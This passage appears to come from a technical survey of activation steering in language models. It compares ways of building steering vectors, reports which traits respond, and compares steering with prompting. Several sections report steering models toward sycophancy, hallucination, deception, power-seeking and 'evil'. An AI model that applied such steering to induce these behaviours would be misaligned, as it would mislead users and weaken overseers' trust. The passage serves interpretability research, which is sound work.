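Skipping the tuning has risks too. Wu and Henriksson used coefficients of 2 and −2 throughout, and in Qwen3-4B the negative direction lowered the quality of short school answers for all seven traits, including one where it was meant to make the model more factual. They conclude that the vectors often disturb the model more than they adjust its style. A smaller coefficient might have done less damage, but they didn't test one.

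### Other ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis is an alternative to subtracting averages. It finds the line along which the activations vary most. In the example, applying it to the four answers gives exactly the direction of (3, −1), because exaggeration happens to be the main thing that varies.

Suppose one answer of each kind is about libraries, and this topic adds 10 to the second entry. The exaggerated answers are now at (3, 1) and (5, 11), and the measured ones at (1, 1) and (1, 13). The mean difference is still (3, −1), since the topic affects both averages equally. But the line of greatest variation now runs almost straight along the second axis, so it mostly reflects whether an answer is about libraries. This is a good reason to look for the line of greatest variation in the differences between paired answers, where the topic has already cancelled.

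Frising and Balcells found something similar in a real model. Their directions of greatest variation were nearly perpendicular to the ones that predicted personality scores at the last token of the prompt. The directions they got for different traits also tended to line up with one another, which suggests these directions reflected something common to all the prompts.

Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches as steering methods on persona traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They built both kinds of vector from 512 filtered examples. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include only answers that passed the coherence threshold.

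| Model | No steering | Mean difference | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.37 | 67.33 | 33.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.10 | 28.00 | 31.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.10 | 80.67 | 36.67 |

The mean difference performed much better in two models and slightly worse in the third. The comparison covered only small models and a few traits, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

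Another option is to train a logistic classifier, which learns a weight for each entry of the activation so that the weighted sum separates exaggerated answers from measured ones. The list of weights is the direction. The classifier gives more weight to entries that separate the two sets reliably, even if the difference is tiny. If one entry differs by 3 on average but varies wildly, and another differs by 0.1 and hardly varies at all, the classifier may rely mostly on the second. That makes sense for detecting hyperbole, but changing an entry that merely accompanies exaggeration may do very little to produce it. In a broad comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026), the mean difference achieved the minimum gain required for inclusion in one table of Gemma-2-2B results, while the classifier and principal-component methods did not.

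Regression uses degrees of a trait instead of two opposed groups. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, with a short explanation for each answer. As Tony Soprano, for instance, the model disagreed that it felt little concern for others. This gave every character five trait scores and a description. They then gave the model each description with ten ordinary questions, recorded its activations and averaged them over all characters with the same score on a trait. Finally, they fitted

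*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *s* is the trait score, *a* is the average activation for that score and *b* is a constant. The fitted weights *w* are the direction.

This method uses the middle of the scale, which the contrast between "exaggerate" and "don't exaggerate" ignores. One weakness is that it fits weights to very few points. Ten questionnaire items scored from 1 to 5 can produce only 41 different totals, so each trait has at most 41 averaged points. Because every activation has thousands of entries, many different sets of weights will fit those points perfectly. Frising and Balcells checked their directions on new material and found that they separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, but the directions steered reliably only when the model had to choose between fixed options.

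For hyperbole, a researcher could try regression without a questionnaire, since the judge has already scored every answer from 0 to 100. An answer that scored 55 would then count as mildly exaggerated instead of counting as much as one that scored 95. But the direction would depend even more on the judge's rubric, so a mistake in the rubric would do more harm.

### HyperSteer: a vector from the instruction alone

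All of these methods need new data for every new trait. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce the vector directly from a written instruction. This second network is a hypernetwork, meaning its output is part of another network's computation. After training, a researcher could type "use hyperbole" and get a vector without collecting any exaggerated answers.

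The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some of the last layers removed. Sun and colleagues built three versions with different inputs. The simplest receives only the steering instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". Another also receives the user's message, such as a request to explain how to sort a list. The most elaborate receives the instruction and the steered model's activations as that model processes the message. In all three versions, a small additional network converts the hypernetwork's final activation into the steering vector.

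During training, the researchers add the vector produced by the hypernetwork to the steered model at layer 20. They compare that model's predictions, token by token, with a target answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote to satisfy both the user's message and the steering instruction. They then use the error to update the hypernetwork, while keeping the steered model frozen. The full training set has about 16,000 instructions with 72 user messages each, or more than a million examples.

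The instructions come from AxBench, a public benchmark for steering. GPT-4o-mini rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's request and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Sun and colleagues tested 500 instructions from the hypernetwork's training set and 500 from outside it, all with new user messages.

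| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with user's message | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

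On unseen instructions, the best version did much better than mean-difference vectors built specifically for their concepts, though the two were tested on different sets of concepts. It still did worse than prompting the model. Performance on unseen instructions rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training instructions, so further gains would need much more data.

Most AxBench concepts are narrow features of text, such as references to Java interfaces or legal terminology, rather than traits of character. Shi and colleagues tested the mean difference on both kinds of target in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 80.67 out of 100 on persona traits and only 0.11 on AxBench. Its low AxBench scores may only mean that it suits broad changes of manner, such as hyperbole, better than mentions of a particular subject. For the same reason, HyperSteer's success on AxBench is weak evidence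 of how it would do with hyperbole.

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer only on examples of what each instruction should produce, leaving out AxBench's negative examples. The method still needs a huge number of answers, collected once before anyone asks for a new trait, and GPT-4o-mini writes them instead of the model under study. Sun and colleagues also tried answers from Gemma itself and got worse results, although they note that the judge, also GPT-4o-mini, may give higher scores to answers in its own style.

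HyperSteer has two drawbacks for a researcher who wants to study a trait and not just produce it. With a mean difference, the researcher can read the exaggerated and measured answers and see what went into the vector. HyperSteer provides no such answers for a new instruction, so if the hypernetwork represented "hyperbole" wrongly, the error would be hard to spot before steering. In the two stronger versions, the vector also changes with the user's message, so there is no single hyperbole direction onto which to project other activations. The version that gives one fixed vector per instruction is the weakest, scoring 0.373 on unseen instructions in the smaller model.

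### Successors in 2026

Later systems have mostly moved further from using a fixed vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLAS, which also takes a written description and learns from positive examples alone. It moves the activation in three small steps instead of adding one vector, and recalculates the direction after each step. Each token gets its own path. A setting called the flow time controls how far the activation moves, much as the coefficient does in ordinary steering.

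On unseen AxBench concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 with Gemma-2-9B, ahead of both HyperSteer and prompting. Its lead over prompting was large in the smaller model but very small in the larger one, where prompting scored 1.091. When Jin and colleagues allowed only one step instead of three, the smaller model's score fell to 0.837, which suggests the curved path helps, at least for these concepts. Like HyperSteer, FLAS needed many examples to generalise, and it overtook prompting only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

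*UniSteer* uses a similar approach and beat the mean difference on persona traits in all three models that Shi and colleagues tested, though by only about one point in Qwen2.5-7B (81.75 against 80.67). UniSteer's training data included material from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, so the traits were not new to it.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) also uses contrasting answers. Its system trains on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers to the same instruction, pooled over many concepts, and then works on concepts it has not seen. It changes the model's attention computations through small added matrices instead of adding a vector. To relate this to ordinary steering, Jafari and colleagues compared the average shift the system caused in the activations with the mean-difference direction for the same concept. The two agreed more closely for some concepts than for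 others, so a single direction is a fair summary of what the system does for only some concepts.

*Persona Dosing* (2026) applies FLAS to character traits. A description selects the trait, and the flow time sets its strength. The system trains on 150 answers for each of seven traits, plus 200 general examples. The trait answers must score at least 50 on the kind of rubric that persona vectors use, so the system still needs the positive half of the earlier procedure, including the judge. Seven traits are also very few compared with the thousands of concepts that HyperSteer and FLAS needed to handle new ones well.

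None of these methods has clearly replaced the simpler alternatives. Yang and colleagues compared activation-steering methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, with prompting and found that none made the model express the target more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects.

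## Behaviours that respond and behaviours that resist

Hyperbole is one of the easiest traits to steer. Zeng and colleagues built vectors for 53 traits in two models, and in both, steering raised the judge's score for hyperbole more than for any other trait. Steering did not raise the score for a teacher's respect for a child's feelings. The procedure may have failed to find a direction for respect, or the models may already have been so respectful that their scores could hardly rise.

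A second survey, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), covers 50 behaviours and compares steering with prompting in Llama 3.1 8B. Its January 2026 revision is titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, so the two surveys together cover three models with about 8 to 20 billion parameters.

### Sorting 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues took their traits from four areas. Nineteen are generic, including hyperbole, sarcasm, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the Big Five personality traits. Seventeen, such as empathy and premature reassurance, describe how a clinician might talk to a patient. Eight are qualities of a primary-school teacher. Nine "agentic" traits, such as resourcefulness, describe how a model carries out tasks.

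Two measurements, baseline expression and gain, determine each trait's label. The baseline expression is the judge's average score without steering. The gain is the score at a coefficient of 2.5, the strongest tested, minus the baseline, averaged over the layers tested (five for some traits, six or seven for others). The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own answers as well as Qwen's.

| Label | Baseline | Gain |
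|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more, rising with the coefficient in at least one layer |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less |

A trait is also intractable if the procedure can't produce a usable vector. For example, using invented scores, a trait that rises from 20 to 60 is steerable, one that rises from 92 to 94 is natural, and one that rises from 15 to 18 is intractable.

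The gain can understate what a vector can do. If steering at layer 20 raises a trait by 40 points and steering at four other layers does nothing, the average gain is 8 and the trait counts as intractable. The same can happen if a trait peaks at a coefficient of 1.5 and has fallen again by the time the coefficient reaches 2.5. When Zeng and colleagues ranked the generic traits in Qwen3-8B by the gain at each trait's best layer, anger was among the highest, though it isn't in the survey's top five by average gain.

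The next table shows how many traits in each area received each label.

| Area | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.39 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.56 |
| Generic | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.36 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.30 |
| Teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.09 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.66 |
| Agentic | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.78 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.42 |

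The generic row for gpt-oss-20b adds up to 18 because it leaves out "evil", for which the model refused to write positive answers. In total, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the difference is in the generic traits, where gpt-oss-20b had more defaults and also more traits that resisted. The two models differ in size, developer and training, so the survey can't show which of these caused the difference.

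All nine agentic traits were natural in both models, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that such behaviour is part of how the models normally work. But the agentic list, like the teaching list, consists almost entirely of good qualities; its traits include being collaborative, goal-oriented and ethical. If it had included giving up early or ignoring instructions, some agentic traits might well have been steerable.

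The clinician traits are more mixed. A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results marked seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six traits were natural in both models, all of them desirable. The seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance (asking open questions before drawing conclusions), was steerable, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation. This pattern fits the idea that training has made good clinical manners the default, though only one person judged which traits were desirable.

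The largest and smallest gains follow a similar pattern.

| Model | Largest gains | Smallest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hyperbolic 42.28, impolite 40.78, protocol-rigid 39.32, hallucinating 38.57, enmeshment 36.55 | Respectful −1.62, dependable −0.51, emotional containment −0.43, peacekeeping −0.33, trustworthiness 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Hyperbolic 45.50, creative/playful 39.76, excessive validation 34.95, sycophantic 32.74, interpretive 29.73 | Humorous −27.40, emotional containment −15.44, empathy −8.37, peacekeeping −5.33, respectful −4.29 |

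(A protocol-rigid clinician works through a checklist whatever the patient says. Enmeshment means treating the patient's view as one's own, and emotional containment means staying steady when the patient is in distress.)

The traits that gain most tend to be exaggerated or undesirable, while those that gain least tend to be what users expect of a helpful assistant. Small differences between gains don't mean much, though. Zeng and colleagues kept the scores of individual answers for only 22 traits, so the rest have no error bars. For those 22, the scores also varied more from answer to answer under strong steering than without it.

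### A cheaper test, and what it reveals about the labels

Testing one trait at 30 combinations of layer and coefficient took 9.6 hours on one high-end graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and up to 12.6 hours for gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose a quick screen without steering. The model answers 20 to 40 questions and the judge scores the answers. The screen labels the trait natural if the average score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write positive examples, and steerable otherwise.

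The screen agreed with the full test on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). A researcher who relied on it could have skipped the full test for 40% of the traits in Qwen3-8B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. The more serious kind of mistake is to skip a trait that could be steered, and the screen made it only once, for optimism in gpt-oss-20b.

Some of this agreement is automatic, since the screen and the full test both use a baseline of 70 as the dividing line. It is more useful to look only at the traits that the screen classifies as steerable. The published counts imply that 28 of 32 such traits responded to steering in Qwen3-8B and 17 of 22 in gpt-oss-20b, which is good enough for deciding what to test first. The screen never builds a vector, so it can't show whether a particular vector works.

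The screen's mistakes also suggest that the labels don't strictly follow the published thresholds. Nine traits scored below 70 on the screen, yet the full test labelled them natural, which should require a baseline of at least 70. Optimism, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, fits none of the three definitions, but Zeng and colleagues called it steerable. They report that moving the baseline threshold to 65 or 75 changed no labels, though six traits had baselines within five points of 70.

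All three oddities would make sense if the gain alone had determined whether a trait was labelled natural or steerable. In that case, some "natural" traits may be only fairly common in the model's ordinary answers. Changing the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits per model. Zeng and colleagues call their labels a coarse division, and the labels do seem more reliable for comparing groups of traits than for judging a single trait.

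### Traits the model already shows

Only some low gains come from a failure to find a direction. The most common cause in this survey is that the model already shows the trait by default. A trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points, so even a perfect vector couldn't make it steerable by Zeng and colleagues' definition. They conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from the model's defaults, but a scale that stops at 100 would produce part of that pattern by itself.

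The direction for a trait that a model already shows by default may still work well for reducing that trait. In Qwen3-8B, the respectfulness score fell by 1.62 points, while the score for impoliteness, which is close to its opposite, rose by 40.78. Steering with a negative coefficient, as *PERSONA* did with its personality vectors, would test this more directly. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

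| Trait | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The vector for "calm" has no effect at positive coefficients, but a coefficient of −1 lowers the score by 41 points. "Dependable" behaves in much the same way, and the score for its opposite, "careless", rises from 2.8 to 96.2 with its own vector. "Self-interested" gained only 13 points out of a possible 92, so the top of the scale can't explain its small gain, though safety training or the rubric might.

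A drop in the trait under negative steering doesn't show that the vector represents the trait either, since any large enough disturbance could make a calm answer less calm. A researcher would also want to check that the answers stay coherent and try a random vector of the same length. Zeng and colleagues tested neither random vectors nor a systematic set of negative coefficients, so their "natural" label doesn't establish that the vector represents the trait.

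A high starting score does not fully explain the large losses in gpt-oss-20b. When a trait is already at the top of the scale, a harmless vector should leave the score roughly unchanged, but humour lost 27.40 points. The strongest coefficient may have damaged the answers, which would lower the score for any trait that depends on skilful writing.

The questions may also have contributed. One humour question is "Tell me a joke", which directly requests humour, so a vector that merely spoiled the joke would appear to suppress humour.

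### Steering two traits at once

Default traits also behave differently when a researcher adds two vectors together. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 each. They compared each trait's score in the pair with the highest score it had reached alone.

A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20, and destructive if both lose more than 20. The last two definitions overlap. For example, a pair would satisfy both if hyperbole fell from 90 to 60 and sarcasm from 80 to 20.

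| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean of the two scores added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.53 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.93 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.02 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | – |

Every destructive pair consisted of two steerable traits, such as evil with sarcastic or angry with evil, while agreeable with conscientious was constructive. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors because a pair that included one never lost both traits. But Qwen3-8B has only three natural generic traits, and all 48 mixed pairs include one of them. The finding may depend on those three traits, and on the model showing them without a vector.

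Many of the destructive pairs may simply be steered too hard. A coefficient of 2.5 was already the maximum for one vector. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each at 2.5, moves the activation as far as one vector at about 3.5. Vectors that point in similar directions move it even further.

The geometry offers some support for this. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite. Destructive pairs were the most similar, averaging 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. However, the differences are small, and similarity alone didn't determine the outcome. Repeating the experiment with smaller coefficients would show how much of the interference is due to strength.

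Other studies combine vectors more carefully. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector first, and also tested a method that removes from the second vector whatever it shares with the first. *PERSONA* added its vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" and raised both extraversion and agreeableness.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) avoids the problem by extracting one direction for the combination of traits. For hyperbole and sarcasm, a researcher would describe a writer who is both exaggerated and sarcastic, then build a single vector from that description. This takes more work, but it doesn't depend on separate vectors for the two traits combining correctly when added.

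### When the model refuses

The standard procedure gave the researchers a vector to test for most traits in the survey, but not for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write positive answers whenever the word appeared in the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues did find a vector that raised the model's score for the trait, so the procedure's failure did not prove that the direction was absent.

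Partial refusal is harder to notice than total refusal. Suppose the model refuses 180 of 200 positive prompts and the filter keeps the other 20 answers. Those 20 probably come from the mildest instructions and the most innocent questions, so the vector may represent only a mild version of the trait.

Without the filter, the 180 refusals would dominate the positive average, and the vector would mostly represent refusal. Researchers can make both problems visible by reporting how many answers in each set passed the filter.

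Enough positive answers don't guarantee a working vector. *Persona Dosing* tested mean-difference vectors in three models and recorded the highest trait score each reached with average coherence at 75 or above.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Sycophantic | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucinating | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |

The vectors for evil had little effect within the coherence limit, although the same procedure worked well for the other two traits in most cases. The trained system in *Persona Dosing* scored between 43.0 and 71.5 for evil under the same limit, so the low scores don't show that these models lack the behaviour. The fixed vector was apparently the limitation.

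For Qwen3-8B, this result seems to contradict the first survey, in which evil was steerable. The studies used different judges and question sets, and they also counted success differently. Zeng and colleagues calculate the gain from trait scores alone, whereas *Persona Dosing* discards any setting that makes the answers too incoherent, so the same vector could succeed by the first measure and fail by the second.

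### Traits that need more than one answer

Some traits can't appear fully in a single reply. Zeng and colleagues allow for this by defining intractable traits to include those that produce no measurable response in a single-turn evaluation (one question and one answer). For such a trait, a low score would reflect a limit of the test, even if the model has a good direction for the trait.

Single answers can also make a trait look more natural than it is. The survey describes a dependable teacher as someone who "follows through" and is a stable presence for the learner. One of its test questions is whether the model can help in a way that feels calm and not confusing. A model can answer that in a reassuring tone, but one reply doesn't show whether it will follow through ten messages later, so the "dependable" score may largely measure how dependable the model sounds.

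The agentic traits have a similar problem. A typical question describes a stalled project and asks the model how it would proceed. Describing a resourceful plan is much easier than being resourceful when a tool fails halfway through a task. That may be another reason all nine agentic traits came out as natural.

A better test would follow the model through a conversation or a task. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) uses a second model to play the user and scores how consistent the first model's style and task commitments are over the whole dialogue. The same design could show whether a steered model stays dependable. It would take more compute, because each score would require several generated turns instead of one.

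Hyperbole doesn't need this treatment because the judge can detect exaggeration from a single answer about umbrellas. This is probably part of why hyperbole does so well in these studies.

### Steering compared with prompting

The comparisons so far have been with the model's unsteered answers. Bas and Novak set a higher standard by comparing steering with a simple instruction of the form "You are" followed by a description. They built each vector from five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions, and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 judged the answers for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

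| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | The Big Five | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Deception, power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth category, style and format, had mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but it often did worse than prompting at writing in capital letters.

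Steering is slightly ahead of prompting for personality and misalignment, by 2.9 and 1.9 points, but Bas and Novak give no error bars for these leads. The gap also varies widely between behaviours. Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points on hallucination, so it must have done worse than prompting on some other misalignment behaviours for the category average to be so close. Psychopathy was one of them, at least in the comparison with prompted Llama.

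The high trait scores come with much lower quality. Across all categories, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. If a user asked how to choose an umbrella, a model steered towards hyperbole in this way might write about the end of civilisation instead, and a judge scoring only exaggeration would give it full marks.

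Bas and Novak don't break these two scores down by category, so it isn't clear how readable the personality answers were. They also warn that an automatic judge may score caricatures higher than subtle, realistic behaviour, which would favour steering, particularly on the trait score.

Some of the damage depends on how strongly the model is steered. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores usually rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily and approached zero at the highest settings. Trait scores fell because the judge could not recognise exaggeration in text that had broken down. A score measured at only one coefficient could therefore come from either side of the peak.

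Building the vector from more answers seems to help. For the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. Bas and Novak suggest that ten examples are enough to find a direction and that a hundred or more reduce the noise in it. They show this for only one persona, so the numbers are at best a rough guide.

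The two comparisons of the categories are hard to reconcile. In the section on coefficients, archetypes and style cues have the highest peak trait scores, while personality and misalignment peak lower and decline sooner. In the final averages, however, personality scores 90.8 and archetypes 67.1. If both sets of results came from the same runs, personality's peak would be at least 90.8, and the archetypes' peak would have to be higher still.

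That would be possible if the final averages included coefficients at which the archetypes had already collapsed, but this is a guess, because Bas and Novak don't say which coefficients the averages cover. Public figures come last in both accounts, so their position is the most dependable part of the ranking.

They also looked for a way to predict which behaviours would respond. Across the 50 behaviours, they found no relationship between how well a vector worked and how far apart its positive and negative examples were, although greater separation might be expected to help. The correlation between separation and trait score was −0.045 (p = 0.756), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

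With only 50 behaviours, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, so a weak relationship is still possible. It is also unclear what Bas and Novak measured, because they describe separation first as the difference between activations, then as the difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. These quantities are very different, so a null result for one would be little evidence about the other. Other properties of a vector may predict success better. Zeng and colleagues report rank correlations of about 0.6 from a regression on whole vectors for 32 traits.

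### Behaviours that need knowledge

Bas and Novak explain the poor results for public figures by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A disposition, such as hyperbole or neuroticism, affects how a model answers almost any question. Playing Marie Curie also requires facts about her life and work, and they argue that a vector can shift a model's style without supplying those facts.

The way researchers build and use the vector makes this plausible. Averaging might preserve a formal, scientific tone but lose the fact that Curie discovered radium. Researchers then add the same vector whatever the user asks, although questions about her birthplace and her first Nobel Prize need different facts.

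*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed shift in the activations can't reproduce how a model recalls a fact. The model uses attention in its upper layers to search for information that fits the question. The paper supports using vectors for skills and dispositions, and text for facts.

The comparison gives prompting an advantage. An instruction that begins "You are Marie Curie" includes her name, which the model can use to retrieve what it learned about her in training, while the steered model has only the vector. The low score therefore shows only that this vector didn't make Llama use what it had learned about her. It doesn't show that Llama lacks the knowledge or has no direction for Curie's manner.

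The archetypes are harder to explain this way. Sounding like a pirate takes some vocabulary but hardly any facts, yet steering scored more than 20 points below prompting on archetypes as a group. Bas and Novak used one layer throughout and suggest that searching over several layers might help the behaviours that did poorly. Until someone runs that search, a low score for an archetype could reflect missing knowledge, the wrong layer or too large a coefficient.

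Steering can also fail on a simple disposition if the vector is built from the wrong contrast. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* tried to store dislikes as vectors in models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Only vectors that contrasted the dislike with its opposite moved the replies in the intended direction. Vectors that contrasted the dislike with its absence pushed the model towards the disliked thing.

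A likely reason is that answers expressing a dislike of olives mention olives, while answers without the dislike don't have to, so the vector encodes the subject as well as the attitude.

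## Vague descriptions and behaviours no one has described

In the olive example, the researchers knew which attitude they wanted to store, but a poor contrast still put something else into the vector. Many trait descriptions are less exact. Some are ambiguous, so the prompt-writing model may not read them as the researcher intended. Others are clear but cover several behaviours, which the studied model may represent separately. A model may also have a habit that nobody has noticed, which leaves no description to start from.

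### Two readings of sycophancy

A common short description of sycophancy is "telling users what they want to hear". One reader might take this to mean flattery, and another, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The table shows what would probably happen if the procedure were applied to each reading. The prompts and answers are invented, and the outcomes are predictions, not experimental results.

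| Step | Sycophancy as flattery | Sycophancy as giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Praises users and their work more than they deserve | Abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees |
| Positive instruction | "Praise the user's work warmly, whatever its quality." | "Adopt the user's view, even if you know it is wrong." |
| Negative instruction | "Judge the user's work on its merits and point out its faults." | "Keep to the correct answer, even if the user disagrees." |
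| Question | "My novel begins 'It was a day.' What do you think?" | "I'm sure Australia's capital is Sydney. Which city is it?" |
| Answer with the trait | "What a stunning opening! Nobody will put it down." | "You're right, it's Sydney." |
| Answer without the trait | "It's too plain to interest most readers." | "It's Canberra." |

For flattery, the subtraction would leave praise, warmth and probably some exclamation marks. For giving in, it would leave agreement with the user, and perhaps something about false statements too, because every answer that gives in is wrong. A model can easily flatter without giving in ("What a brilliant question! It's Canberra") or give in without flattering ("You're right, it's Sydney"). A judge with the flattery rubric and one with the giving-in rubric would score these two replies in opposite ways.

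If the researcher supplies only the short description, the prompt-writing model has to interpret it, and may well use both readings. The template in *The Assistant Axis* makes this likely, because it calls for five pairs of instructions, each covering a different aspect of the trait. Suppose three pairs are about flattery and two are about giving in. In a simplified example where each activation has two entries, suppose flattery shifts the activation by (4, 0) and giving in shifts it by (0, 4). The average shift is then (2.4, 1.6). This vector pushes the model 60% as far towards flattery as a vector for flattery alone would, and 40% as far towards giving in as a vector for giving in alone would.

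The filter can then change the mixture, as it did when enthusiasm scored highly under the hyperbole rubric. If only praise scores highly under the sycophancy rubric, the judge discards the answers that give in and the vector becomes (4, 0).

Checking for this takes little extra computation, because the researcher already has the activations for every answer and can use them to compute a separate vector from each pair of instructions. If the vectors from the praise instructions and the giving-in instructions point in very different directions, the description needs rewriting.

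Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, came close to testing the effect of wording. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. They presented every set in seven formats and built a vector from each format by subtracting averages. The formats combined up to three elements: a written instruction, five worked examples and an answer already attached to the question.

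Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no format steered clearly better than the others on average. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), is a longer account that also compares the formats question by question. The formats tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with many correlations above 0.8, but their results on individual questions were much less correlated. The format with only worked examples was negatively correlated with many of the others. Two vectors for the same trait can therefore have similar average scores while working on different questions.

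The formats changed how the researchers conveyed a behaviour, not how they defined it, so this didn't test rewording. Some of the disagreement also arises because the activation comes from just after the answer when one is attached, and from just before it otherwise. But the three formats without an attached answer share the same position, and their vectors still had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44. The direction therefore seems to depend on whether a behaviour is conveyed by instruction or by example, so it might depend on wording too.

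### One word for several behaviours

A clear description can still be too broad. For example, "Flatters users, gives up correct answers under pressure and echoes their political opinions" is hard to misread, but it lists three behaviours. Whether one vector can represent all three depends on the model, not on the wording. A single vector is a reasonable summary if the three behaviours always vary together inside the model. Otherwise, it is a compromise that may not represent any of them well.

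A researcher can test whether the parts of a vaguely described trait are separate behaviours by writing a description for each part, building a vector from each description, and scoring every part while steering with each vector. Comparing the vectors' directions isn't enough, because the formats Braun and colleagues tested gave dissimilar vectors with similar average effects. In Zeng and colleagues' survey, sycophancy and excessive validation had similar gains in gpt-oss-20b, but that doesn't show whether their vectors produced the same behaviour.

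*The Assistant Axis* studied roles such as "robot" as well as traits, and it separated two behaviours that a role's name could describe. A judge first sorted the answers by how completely the model took on the role. In some answers the model played a robot throughout and never mentioned being an AI, while in others it still called itself an AI but had some of a robot's manner. The researchers averaged the two kinds of answer separately, so one role could produce two vectors instead of a single vector that mixed playing a character with only sounding like one.

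Extra parts can also enter a dataset by accident. One of the 36 behaviours is corrigibility, here meaning willingness to accept neutral changes to one's goals. The positive instruction covers changes that are "neutral, equally beneficial, or aligned with human desires", but a change that people want may not be neutral. One worked example offers the model an equally neutral goal, while another offers "additional improvements". If a model accepted improvements but refused pointless changes, the dataset would count these as opposite answers about the same behaviour.

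### Measuring whether the differences agree

When a target mixes several behaviours, the activation differences from different pairs of answers should point in different directions. Braun and colleagues measured this with what they call directional agreement. For each pair, they subtracted the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it, then calculated the cosine similarity between that difference and the finished vector. They averaged the results.

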